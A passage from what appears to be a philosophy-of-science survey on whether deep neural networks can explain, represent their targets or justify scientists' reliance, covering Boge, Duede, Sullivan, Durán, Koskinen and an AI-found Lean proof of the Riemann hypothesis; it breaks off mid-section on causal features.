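Boge's main example from recent science is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experiments. Boge compares some 300,000 structures known from experiments with more than 200 million predicted ones, and says AI has solved a 50-year-old prediction problem. But he considers it an open question why a protein folds the way it does. Zakharova (2024) likewise finds in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that AlphaFold predicts without revealing the principles behind its success.

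AlphaFold2's designers, however, did build in scientific knowledge, including information about the evolution of proteins, the forces between molecules and the geometry of possible shapes. Boge acknowledges that his description of networks as purely data-driven fits such systems less well. The built-in knowledge narrows the range of shapes that the system can predict, but it doesn't give biologists the steps by which a chain folds.

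Boge also disagrees with the philosopher Emily Sullivan about what limits the understanding scientists can gain from deep learning models. Sullivan blames "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, and thinks that opacity alone is a minor obstacle. Boge replies that there is a further obstacle, because scientists also don't know what the network has extracted from the data. Laboratory measurements can confirm a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold2 to within the width of an atom, but biologists may still not know which features of the amino-acid chain led to the prediction.

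Boge is more hopeful in his recent work with de Regt. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, they see some evidence that networks might independently acquire complex physical concepts, including ones that matter for understanding new particles. More broadly, Beisbart notes in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that many philosophers deny that deep networks provide any understanding of the world, while others have begun to argue that they can.

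In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that methods for explaining a network's output can lead to real scientific understanding if they are part of a larger research process and produce claims that scientists can test. Suppose such a method indicated that AlphaFold2 relies on two particular amino acids to predict a certain fold. Biologists could replace one of them in the laboratory and see whether the protein still folds the same way. If it didn't, they would have learned something about the protein as well as the network.

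## Duede's case that networks are highly idealized models of their targets

Boge's doubts are mainly about the weights and neurons inside a network. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that a trained network as a whole represents its target, although we have no good reason to think that its separate parts do. If so, a network can be a scientific model even if nobody can interpret it the way a physicist interprets the equation for a spring.

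### Two senses of "representation"

When an image produces activity in a hidden layer, computer scientists routinely call that activity the network's "representation" of the image. Duede thinks this usage conflates a functional idea of representation with a relational one.

A functional representation is an activation pattern that plays a role in the network's computation. In the invented hospital example, some hidden neurons might become active whenever an X-ray shows the metal marker, and the output layer might use their activity to raise the predicted probability of pneumonia. An engineer who knows nothing about lungs could confirm this by suppressing the pattern and checking whether the output changes.

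A relational representation is a model that stands for something outside itself, its target, as the oscillator equation stands for a weight on a spring.

Something can represent in the relational sense but not the functional sense, or the reverse. A paper map stands for a city but has no function inside a mechanism. The neurons that respond to the marker have a function in the network whether or not a doctor could learn anything about pneumonia from them. So an engineer who says that a network "has learned a representation of pneumonia" may be right in the functional sense, but a doctor who understands the claim in the relational sense expects too much of the network.

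### Why the whole network represents

Duede's argument that networks represent in the relational sense begins with their inputs and outputs. Each input to the X-ray network denotes the brightness of one point in the image, and the output denotes the chance that the patient has pneumonia. The trained function connects the two, so as a whole it stands for a relation between chest images and disease.

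A network may represent that relation badly, as the one that relies on the marker does, and still be a model of it, just as an inaccurate map of Paris is still a map of Paris.

Boge could accept much of this, since he also thinks that people give the inputs and outputs their meaning. But the argument also works for very simple things, such as a printed tide table. The table's entries denote times and water levels, so it represents the tides in a harbor, yet nobody can learn from it why the water rises.

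Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises a similar worry about triviality. On some philosophical accounts, scientists establish a representation by matching parts of a model to features of the target. People who use a general-purpose network don't normally do this, so on these accounts their network doesn't represent the target. On other accounts, a model represents a target if people are justified in using it to draw conclusions about that target. A network can meet this condition, but perhaps only if almost any inference counts. Kieval finds neither result satisfying.

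Predictive success can also be evidence that a network represents its target. According to the "no miracles" argument, the best explanation for the predictive success of science is that its theories are approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, defend a version of this for systems such as AlphaFold2, which they think accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. How strongly success supports this conclusion depends on how varied the success is. The marker network also predicted well in its own hospital, but for a reason unrelated to lungs. AlphaFold2's success with proteins whose structures nobody had published is much better evidence, though biologists still can't tell from it which part of the network is responsible.

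### From the whole to the parts

Duede examines two arguments that a network's parts might represent something if the whole network does, one based on composition and the other on distributed coding. Duede finds that neither yet justifies interpreting single neurons and weights as representing parts of the target.

The meaning of "The street is wet" is composed from the meanings of its words. But a whole can have a meaning that its smallest parts lack. The letter "w", for example, doesn't denote part of the wetness. Somebody therefore has to show that neurons are like words rather than letters.

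A neuron doesn't represent part of the target just because it computes a definite quantity from meaningful inputs. For example, a neuron in the first hidden layer might compute 0.3 times the brightness at one point minus 0.8 times the brightness at another. But every neuron in an untrained network with random weights also computes some quantity of this kind. If that were enough to represent part of the target, the network would represent the lungs before any training.

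Starting from the outputs doesn't help either, because different weights can give the same function. In Boge's exclusive-or network, one could make the second hidden neuron's value ten times as large and change the −2 that multiplies it to −0.2, and every output would stay the same. The meaning of the output therefore can't fix what the −2 means. (The number for friction in the oscillator equation also changes if the physicist measures time in minutes. But she knows how to convert it, and she knows that it stands for friction in either unit.)

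The second route examines patterns across neurons instead of single neurons. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) distinguishes local coding, where one neuron encodes a concept, from distributed coding, where a pattern across several neurons does. In its example, the activity for an image of an elephant and a pink ball is roughly the sum of the activities for each object alone.

A toy version needs only two neurons. Suppose a shadow on the lung adds (1, 1) to their activity and the metal marker adds (1, −1):

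| X-ray shows | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| shadow only | 1 | 1 |
| marker only | 1 | −1 |
| both | 2 | 0 |

When the first neuron is at 1, the X-ray could show either sign, so this neuron alone means neither "shadow" nor "marker". Anyone who knows the code can still recover both, because half the sum of the two neurons' values gives the shadow and half the difference gives the marker. Distributed coding therefore explains why single neurons can look meaningless, but patterns across neurons may still have meanings.

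But the observer had to know the code. The same numbers also fit a reading in which the first neuron counts the signs and the second compares them. Experiments on the network might show which of these quantities the later layers use. That would establish a functional representation, but showing that the pattern stands for something in the patient takes a further argument. Kieval makes this point about methods that read or alter a network's internal activity, arguing that they mainly explain the network and don't necessarily give people a usable model of the target.

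None of this proves that the parts have no meaning, and researchers have found internal features that people can interpret, such as the two neurons in SciNet. In the 2025 revision, Duede claims that "in general" we have no good reason to expect such parts. This claim depends on the current evidence, so new evidence could overturn it.

### Between a regression and a lattice gas

To place networks among other models, Duede compares them with two familiar kinds. At one end of the scale is a linear regression, such as this invented one:

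blood pressure = 90 + 0.5 × age + 2 × (grams of salt per day)

Every term in the regression has a meaning. The 0.5, for example, means that among people who eat the same amount of salt, average blood pressure is half a unit higher for each additional year of age. Kieval adds that people can still interpret the terms one at a time when a regression has thousands of them and is too big for anyone to take in, so size is not what makes networks different.

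The lattice gas, a model of fluids, is at the other end. Its identical particles move along a regular grid in only a few directions, each advancing one grid point per time step. When particles collide, they change direction according to fixed rules that preserve their number and total momentum. Real molecules don't move this way, but the model's density and flow, averaged over many grid points, behave much like those of a real fluid. These averages represent the fluid's density and flow, even though no single particle represents a molecule.

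Duede put networks toward the lattice gas end, which is why the first version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* called them "highly idealized models". The comparison answers the objection that networks can't be scientific models because they are c-instrumental, in Boge's sense. A model can be a respectable scientific model even if its small parts match nothing in particular.

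However, physicists know why the lattice gas works. An early version on a square grid gave the wrong flows because the result depended on the direction of the grid lines. A triangular grid largely fixed this. Physicists learned from such work that the conservation rules and enough symmetry matter, while the shape of the molecules does not. Users of a network usually have no comparable account of which details it can safely get wrong.

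### Idealizations that nobody chose

When philosophers defend idealized models, they usually assume that the modeler, like the climate modelers of the 1950s, knows which of her assumptions are false and can revise them.

People who build networks do make some choices like hers. They shrink the images, decide which measurements to include, and choose how the layers connect. Kieval agrees with Sullivan that choices about data and architecture involve idealizing assumptions. The builders made these assumptions and can revise them, for instance by using higher-resolution images.

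But training, rather than anyone's decision, caused the hospital network to ignore the shadow whenever it conflicted with the marker. The doctors may not know about this distortion, in which case they can't predict where it will cause errors. Calling it an idealization makes an undetected mistake sound like a modeling decision. Duede's defenders could reply that whether a model is idealized depends on how it relates to its target, however that relation came about. The word can be used that way, but then a model can be idealized even if its users don't know what is false in it.

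Idealized models also usually give up accuracy for simplicity. A network trained on measurements of a real spring may predict its motion better than the oscillator equation, but it is much harder to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) says that machine learning models can count as "toy models" as long as they facilitate genuine scientific inquiry. A network that researchers use only for its predictions may not meet that condition.

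Duede seems to have moved away from calling networks "highly idealized". In the abstract of the March 2025 revision, he drops the label and instead describes their capacity to represent as "largely global". This wording seems better because it keeps the argument about inputs and outputs without implying that anyone decided what to leave out.

Kieval proposes that designers can partly make up for the missing meanings by building theory into the architecture. AlphaFold2, for example, pushes its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 from C, then A can be at most 9 from C. A general-purpose network would have to learn this rule from data. Kieval thinks such constraints give scientists some reason, though not conclusive, to believe that a network has learned real structure. The constraints don't show which parts of the network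 represent what.

### Sullivan's alternative: link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan shifts attention from the inside of the network to the evidence around it. She argues that people often learn from models without knowing how they work in detail. For example, a computer can calculate 7! by keeping a running product, or by storing the multiplications and carrying them out at the end. A climate scientist whose simulation uses factorials doesn't need to know which method it uses. People can also learn from Schelling's model without following each dot on the board.

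Schelling's model would explain very little if people knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. Sullivan thinks networks are not that opaque. Engineers know how they trained the network, and they can get a rough idea of what it relies on from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an output.

In her view, understanding is limited mostly by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Schelling's model could help explain segregation in actual cities only after studies of people, rather than closer study of the model itself, had provided some limited evidence for its mechanism in the early 1990s.

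Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine checkups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It suggests hypotheses about disease, but the link is still uncertain.
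- A network for skin cancer reportedly classified images better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole with melanoma, so the link is much stronger, at least for white skin, which made up most of the training data.
- A network trained on photographs from dating websites guessed which of two people identified as gay, and was right for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women when it had five photographs of each person. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and photo conventions, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory. Here the link is weakest.

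The three cases differ in how much people can learn from them but not in opacity, so Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference. This is Mill's method of difference again, and it supports the claim that external evidence matters. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Showing that would require comparing networks that differ in opacity but have equally good evidence. And in the third case, saliency maps helped reveal the problem, so knowing more about what the network used improved people's judgment of the link.

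### What kind of evidence helps

The evidence that can reduce link uncertainty depends on the claim. Researchers can check whether other models find the same pattern to establish a correlation, but they need research beyond the model, such as clinical trials or long-term patient studies, to establish a cause.

The skin cancer network shows why this distinction matters. Sullivan takes it to capture dependencies of the form "if these visual patterns had not been present, this mole would not have been a melanoma". That may be fine as a rule for diagnosis, but it is false as a claim about intervention, because covering the mole with makeup removes the pattern and leaves the cancer. The dermatologists' evidence supports a link between the disease and its visible effects. This evidence can help explain why a doctor should examine a particular mole, which is the kind of understanding Sullivan has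 in mind, but it doesn't explain why melanomas develop.

The data need checking too. In one study of racial bias in US police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. If those records are wrong, a model can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about bias. The researchers suggested that asking drivers their race, or having a third party judge it from license photographs, might reduce errors.

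### Higher stakes, more evidence

How much evidence is enough also depends on what happens if the model is wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk, and Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, applies it to opacity. A simple calculation, which is not hers, shows the idea. Suppose that accepting a claim does good worth B if it is true and harm worth C if it is false, while not accepting it changes nothing. Accepting it is worthwhile if its probability p satisfies

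pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

A probability just over 50% is enough if the harm and the benefit are equal, but it must exceed 95% if the harm is 19 times the benefit. Sullivan points out that people have justified racism, sexism and eugenics with theories that a person's character shows in their face. She therefore asks for more evidence to accept the claims about faces and sexual orientation than to accept a competing theory without that history.

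When the stakes are high, researchers also need to know more about the network itself. Scientists deliberately build into a traditional model how one quantity depends on another, but with a network they have to extract these dependencies after training and check that they match what the network does. The tools for this are imperfect. A saliency map, for example, can look the same for several different classifications. Sullivan thinks researchers should use a more reliable method when an error would do serious harm, even if it takes more computing time, though a faster method would do for handwritten digits.

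One could accept all this as advice about when to act on a model and still deny that the stakes affect what it explains. Sullivan makes the stronger claim that the stakes affect when people may accept a model as explanatory. But whether hormones influence faces doesn't depend on how much damage a mistake would do, so the stakes seem to affect people's right to claim understanding more than whether they have it.

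### Where Boge, Duede and Sullivan disagree

Sullivan later argued, in work that Kieval discusses, that networks represent their targets in the way that toy models such as Schelling's do. With that addition, the three positions look like this:

| | Boge | Duede | Sullivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a network represent its target? | The whole function may, in a limited sense | Yes, because its inputs and outputs denote states of the target | Yes, as a toy model does |
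| At what grain? | The parameters need no meaning, though some internal parts work as stand-ins for concepts | The whole network; in general, no good reason to expect meaningful parts | The high-level features it relies on, not its inner details |
| What is missing for an explanation? | Knowing what the network has learned, and having concepts for it | Grounds for treating its internal parts as parts of the target | Evidence that the dependencies it uses hold in the target |

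Sullivan and Boge are now fairly close on the first question. They disagree more on the last one, partly because prediction and explanation are being treated alike. Doctors could check Deep Patient's predictions against later diagnoses without knowing how it worked internally. But they couldn't run a trial on the reason for a prediction until somebody had worked out what that reason was. Sullivan notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that machine learning models are driven by data and not by a theory or hypothesis, so no designer can simply look the reason up. To get the evidence Sullivan wants for an explanation, researchers first need some of the knowledge that Boge says they lack.

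Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the skin cancer network that seems to track moles with irregular borders. Dermatologists already have the concept of an irregular border and good evidence that it is a warning sign, so Boge's and Sullivan's demands are largely met. Duede's is not yet met, because the researchers still have to show that the pattern stands for the border and doesn't just happen to accompany it in their images. For a pattern that Deep Patient uses to predict schizophrenia, they might have to meet all three demands.

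## What justifies scientists in relying on a network's output

A biologist can plan an experiment around a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold2 without knowing how the system arrived at it. She doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong, even though she may lack everything that Boge, Duede and Sullivan ask of an explanation. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what entitles her to rely on the prediction. He assumes that something does, but he goes through the usual grounds for relying on something in science and concludes that none of them applies to networks.

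### A good track record

People often rely on something because it has worked before. Duede argues that the overall record of deep learning cannot justify relying on a network, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. Scientists instead look at how well a particular network does on held-out examples.

But networks with equal scores can behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem "underspecification" in 2020. They trained networks that differed only in details such as their random starting weights, and found that the networks did about equally well on held-out data but not under new conditions. If the metal marker in the invented pneumonia example had matched the diagnosis in 80% of the first hospital's patients, a network that followed the marker would have had the same score there as one that followed the shadow, and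 doctors could not have told from the test which one they had.

The other problem is that a test can miss rare cases with very large losses. In many fields, extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Suppose a model's loss is usually 1 per case, but is 100,000 in one case out of 10,000. The average loss is then about 11. A test with 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including none of the large losses, in which case the average loss will look like 1. The same test gives a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, so this objection matters most where some errors are far worse than others.

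Scientists usually can't read the rule that a network follows, so they can't use it to discard networks that rely on the wrong things. Duede concludes that a good score alone is not enough to justify relying on a network's output.

### Instruments that work by physics

A Geiger counter contains gas in a strong electric field. When radiation knocks an electron out of a gas atom, the field drives the electron into other atoms, which lose electrons in turn. This avalanche produces a pulse of current. Anyone who knows that radiation causes the pulse has a good reason to trust the counter's readings.

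People can justifiably rely on a physical instrument without knowing the theory behind it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could explain refraction properly, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. Users need to find out under what conditions the instrument works, and the physical process makes it reliable under those conditions.

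Duede denies that networks work like this, because a trained network is a mathematical function. The computer that runs it obeys the laws of physics, but anyone with enough time could calculate the same output on paper.

This is less decisive than it looks, because the world does affect the network's output. The patient's lungs affect the X-ray, which affects the output. In the hospital with the metal markers, the marker affects the output too. Mercury expands with heat in every hospital, but the doctors lack a reason to expect the connection between output and disease to be the same in the next one.

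### Instruments that work by theory

Computer simulations are a better match, since they too are calculations. Scientists use them for equations they can't solve exactly, such as those for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). The program advances time in small steps and calculates an approximate new state at each step.

A simpler equation, dx/dt = −x, shows why people can believe the results. In the most basic method, each step of length h multiplies x by 1 − h. Starting from x = 1, ten steps of 0.1 give 0.349 and twenty steps of 0.05 give 0.358, while the true value is 0.368. Halving the step roughly halves the error, and mathematicians can prove that it will. They also know that the method fails with steps longer than 2, because the size of x then grows when it should shrink.

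Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that simulations raise new philosophical problems for this reason. Duede thinks scientists can accept this ignorance because they know the equations, the method of solving them and the conditions under which the method works.

Scientists know that a network computes weighted sums and passes them from layer to layer, but not what principle those sums carry out or when that principle applies. Researchers who study the insides of networks hope to find such principles. Duede replied in 2022 that there was no good reason to assume such principles exist, since the common methods described only how an output responds to changes in a particular input.

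### Experts

Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, and the physicist can't follow the proof. She may still have good reason to believe it, because the mathematician is well regarded and other experts have reviewed the proof. But those reasons count only because somebody has examined the proof itself. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

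Duede claims that even if networks have reasons, nobody can evaluate them. A saliency map estimates how the output would change if the input changed, and researchers have to guess from this what the network is responding to. Mathematicians who doubt a colleague's theorem ask her for the proof instead of trying to infer her reasons from her answers to slightly different questions.

This step is more outdated than the others because language models now write out arguments for their answers, and people can check some of those arguments.

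### Whether the list is complete

Duede rules out the familiar grounds for relying on networks and concludes that whatever justifies this reliance must be new to philosophy. This follows only if he has considered every familiar ground. He expects the new justification to come from experiments on the networks themselves, but leaves the details open.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes networks as measurement instruments that learn. The designers of a traditional instrument decide in advance how its readings relate to the quantity it measures. In a learned instrument, the training data and the loss function determine this relation, so two networks can measure supposedly the same quantity in systematically different ways. Learned instruments also add uncertainty that comes from not knowing enough about the measuring process, rather than from random noise. Averaging repeated measurements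 reduces noise, but a doctor learns nothing new by running the same X-ray through the same network again.

Duede could accept this as a description of his new category. Trained animals are a harder case for him, because they suggest that the category isn't new. Police rely on dogs to find explosives, although nobody designed the rule a dog follows and the dog can't explain it. Handlers can test a dog in the places where it will work, with explosives hidden by someone else so that the handler can't reveal where they are. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, failed that sort of test. Perhaps networks need to be tested in the same way, and a philosophy of reliance on trained things could start from such tests.

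### When the output is only a suggestion

Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. In a companion paper published in 2023, Duede argues that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding. If the output only suggests a claim, and they then support the claim by other means, they don't need to know how the network works.

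His first case is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot both by the geometry of the space around it and by algebraic quantities such as its signature, a whole number. They thought the two descriptions might be connected but didn't know how. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, and its predictions were correct about 78% of the time, which made a connection likely. The team then measured which inputs most affected the predictions and found three: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity μ, and another quantity λ.

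From these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ. They guessed a formula that related it to the signature, constructed knots that violated the formula, and corrected it. The result was a theorem about the large class of knots called hyperbolic:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is the same number for all these knots. The mathematicians proved the theorem in the usual way, without relying on the network.

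One could object that the team already looked inside the network when they measured which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the inputs were never opaque, and that the team could have found the important ones by trying different combinations, though more slowly. He could have added that the proof would be just as good if they had picked the three numbers by luck.

The second case is a 2018 study in which Phoebe DeVries and colleagues sought a better theory of where aftershocks occur. The existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They divided the ground into small cells and trained a network to predict, from data about the main shock, which cells would have an aftershock. The network scored 0.85. Near the main shock, its probabilities bore little relation to those from the theory, which suggested that the theory was missing something.

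The geophysicists then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that describe changes in stress, including the maximum change in shear stress, each accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Theorists had not considered these quantities relevant. Duede points out that it doesn't matter whether the network represents any of them, because the new theory has to be justified by its own physics and predictions.

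The earthquake case is weaker than the knot case because it didn't end in a proof. The geophysicists chose the three quantities because these matched the network's predictions, so a mistake in the network could have carried over into the theory. To rule this out, they would need to test the theory on earthquakes that weren't used to find it. The network was also less necessary than it seemed, since Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported in 2019 that a simple statistical formula with two parameters scored just as well.

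Opacity is a drawback even in discovery. A team that tests only the 50 compounds a network ranks highest will find out which of those fail, but not which good ones the network ranked too low. This makes the team miss opportunities, but doesn't lead it to believe anything false. Relying on a network is harder to justify when nobody checks its output, such as when a doctor acts at once on its diagnosis.

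### Durán's answer: many signs of reliability

Duede considers the possible grounds one at a time, but several grounds that are too weak separately could be strong enough together. Durán takes roughly this position in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán applies this to algorithms, arguing that scientists don't have to look inside the network but do need evidence from outside it that it is reliable. He sorts this evidence into three types of "reliability indicators".

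The first type of justification is technical, such as good results in validation tests. The second is a connection with scientific knowledge, which people make by building that knowledge into the system or by comparing its outputs with what they already know. The third is the scientific community's response, including debate and attempts to replicate the results.

Durán's main example shows why the first type is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, including roughly 730 of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network scored 0.954 on the same scale as the aftershock predictions. When they shuffled the labels and trained it again, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence against overfitting. They also claimed to have found a law about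 the faces of non-criminals.

The network looked reliable by technical standards, but Wu and Zhang had not connected it with any theory of crime, and who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions. Durán concludes that the network's classification of a face as criminal did not justify them in believing that the person was a criminal.

He contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system contained knowledge about how diseases, genes and drugs are related. Other researchers then pointed out that the drug weakens a defense against viruses and could harm some patients, and the two sides debated how much this mattered. Durán also imagines a second system that suggests the same drug from patterns in data alone. He thinks researchers should not accept its suggestion until they have connected it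 with what they know about the disease.

This is close to how scientists argue about networks in practice. It helps less in deciding whether to rely on a particular network, because Durán deliberately leaves open how to rank the indicators and what to do when they conflict. The second type also works best when the output is unsurprising. If a network flags something that only new concepts could explain, as in Boge's predicament, there may be no accepted knowledge for the output to agree with.

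### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a different objection to reliabilism. Suppose a face recognition system has identified suspects correctly for years and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One error hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks an error this bad can be enough for people to stop regarding the system as reliable. Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge (*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, 2025).

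One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4, and the software had been excellent when judged by how often it succeeded. But Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity, and the software failed when it tried to store a number based on that velocity in a format with a maximum of 32,767.

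Durán's response depends on what caused the error:

- It may have been bad luck, such as a random fault in the computer. If the error doesn't recur when people run the program again under the same conditions, they can go on regarding it as reliable.
- The circumstances may have changed. A face recognition system developed for uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their reliance on it until the masks come off or somebody adapts the system.
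- People may have relied on the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did when they relied on accuracy. They then have to adopt a better one, even if this changes their view of the system.
- An indicator may have been missing. NarxCare, a system that estimates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and other experts to question the output.

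The first remedy does little for trained networks. Their weights are fixed after training, so they normally give the same answer to the same input, and nearly every error will recur. The second remedy works for masks because anyone can see a mask. It wouldn't have helped the doctors in the pneumonia example, who didn't know that the marker mattered and so had no reason to stop relying on the network when the marker no longer matched the diagnosis. People can't tell which changes of circumstance are dangerous unless they know something about what the network uses, and Durán hoped to do without that knowledge.

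He admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case, and he asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty. The question seems fair, since human experts also make terrible mistakes and are still considered experts. But in asking it he concedes that reliability depends on how bad the errors are as well as on the success rate, as in Sullivan's argument about inductive risk.

### Koskinen on trust

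*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) focuses more on the people around the network. Members of a research team can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another. Many philosophers take this to be trust in a moral sense, which differs from relying on an instrument such as a thermometer because a colleague can betray it, for example by faking data.

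On this view, scientists who use an instrument they don't understand are trusting other people. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she can trust the engineers who do. Koskinen argues that scientists can't rely on deep networks in this way, because not even the developers can follow how a network reaches its results, so nobody could take full responsibility for those results.

As a result, errors can be strange. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colorful patch that makes image classifiers label almost any picture containing it as a toaster. A scientist would notice an error this obvious but might well miss a subtler one. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use such systems, but objects that it does not address who is answerable for them.

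One possible reply is that human minds are opaque too. The philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks tools can become part of a person's mind, points out that people rely on their memories without monitoring how memory works. Perhaps a scientist and her network could form a single agent in the same way. Koskinen answers that a scientist has to give a justification that others can examine, and that her claim isn't accepted because of the thinking that led her to it. The justification need not resemble that thinking. A network's output may have no such justification.

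Koskinen's demand that someone fully understand the instrument seems too strong. Companies can take responsibility for drugs that work in ways nobody fully understands because they can take responsibility for the trials. A network's developers could likewise take responsibility for how they tested it and for disclosing where they hadn't tested it. But this wouldn't meet Koskinen's other demand, that people be able to examine the justification for each individual claim.

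### When an AI system supplies a proof

In mathematics, AI systems can now meet that demand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a way to spare mathematicians much of the repeated checking that proofs require.

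Nobody could check this proof by reading it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all its arguments. Yet the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified it as correct the next day. They explain why in their statement, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026).

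Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis to make sure it was correct. Dozens of people now compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's version, not an easier theorem with the same name. Several separate checkers then went through the exported proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, based on set theory, never to accept a false proof.

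In Duede's terms, Claude's contribution belongs to discovery. The justification comes from the checkers, which are instruments of a kind he accepts because people wrote them to apply known rules of logic. Mathematicians can therefore believe the theorem without knowing anything about Claude's weights or track record. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that having one computer check another's work is circular. The part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and people have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

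The case also changes the comparison with experts. Humphreys's example of something people can survey step by step, unlike a computation, was a mathematical proof. Nobody can survey this proof as a whole, although anyone who knows Lean can examine individual steps. Hardwig's chain of authority would end with a proof that no single person has read. But the evidence is public, as Koskinen requires, and the people who examined the formal statement and ran the checkers can answer for what they did.

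Understanding a result is separate from being justified in relying on it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they still have to work out the new ideas that make the proof succeed.

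### Why a prediction is different

A checker can establish a theorem from the files alone because they contain the theorem and the axioms and definitions it follows from. Checking files alone can't establish that a patient has pneumonia, because that depends on the condition of her lungs.

An X-ray network's function is explicit, so people can prove things about it. They could prove that a certain image gives an output of 0.9. They might also prove that removing the metal marker never changes the output by more than 0.01, which would be useful because it would rule out one shortcut. But neither proof would establish that nine out of ten patients with such images have pneumonia, because that requires examining patients.

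Language models, including those that choose experiments, can also give reasons for empirical claims. A model might cite drug trials or derive a prediction from a law of physics. Scientists can then look up the trials, check the derivation (perhaps in Lean) and consider whether the law applies. If the reasons are good enough, it doesn't matter how the model came up with them or whether they led it to its answer. But a proof shows only that the derivation is valid. The trials may still have been badly run, and the law may not apply.

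An experiment can confirm a bare prediction, such as a protein shape from AlphaFold2, but each experiment covers only one protein or a few. Experiments have determined the structures of only a tiny share of the proteins AlphaFold2 has covered, so a biologist usually has no experiment to consult. She has to rely on the system's accuracy for other proteins, the scientific knowledge its designers built into it, and her own judgment of whether her protein is similar enough to the ones that have been checked.

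## Do causal features predict better in new settings?

When a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere, some of the patterns behind its predictions may no longer hold. Nastl and Hardt compared models that use all available inputs with models restricted to causes of the predicted quantity, and the models that used everything did better in new settings in all 16 tasks. Many researchers have hoped that causes would be more dependable than other inputs, so that a model restricted to them would lose less accuracy in a new setting.

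### Why causes might hold up better

The hypothesis assumes that a mechanism can stay the same while the conditions around it change. If smoking damages lungs in the same way in every city, smokers should have a similar risk of lung disease in each one, however many people smoke there.

The formal version needs two assumptions. The inputs X must include all the direct causes of the outcome Y, and new settings must differ from the old one only through interventions on the inputs. If these interventions can be arbitrarily large, the predictor based on the causal mechanism has the lowest worst-case error:

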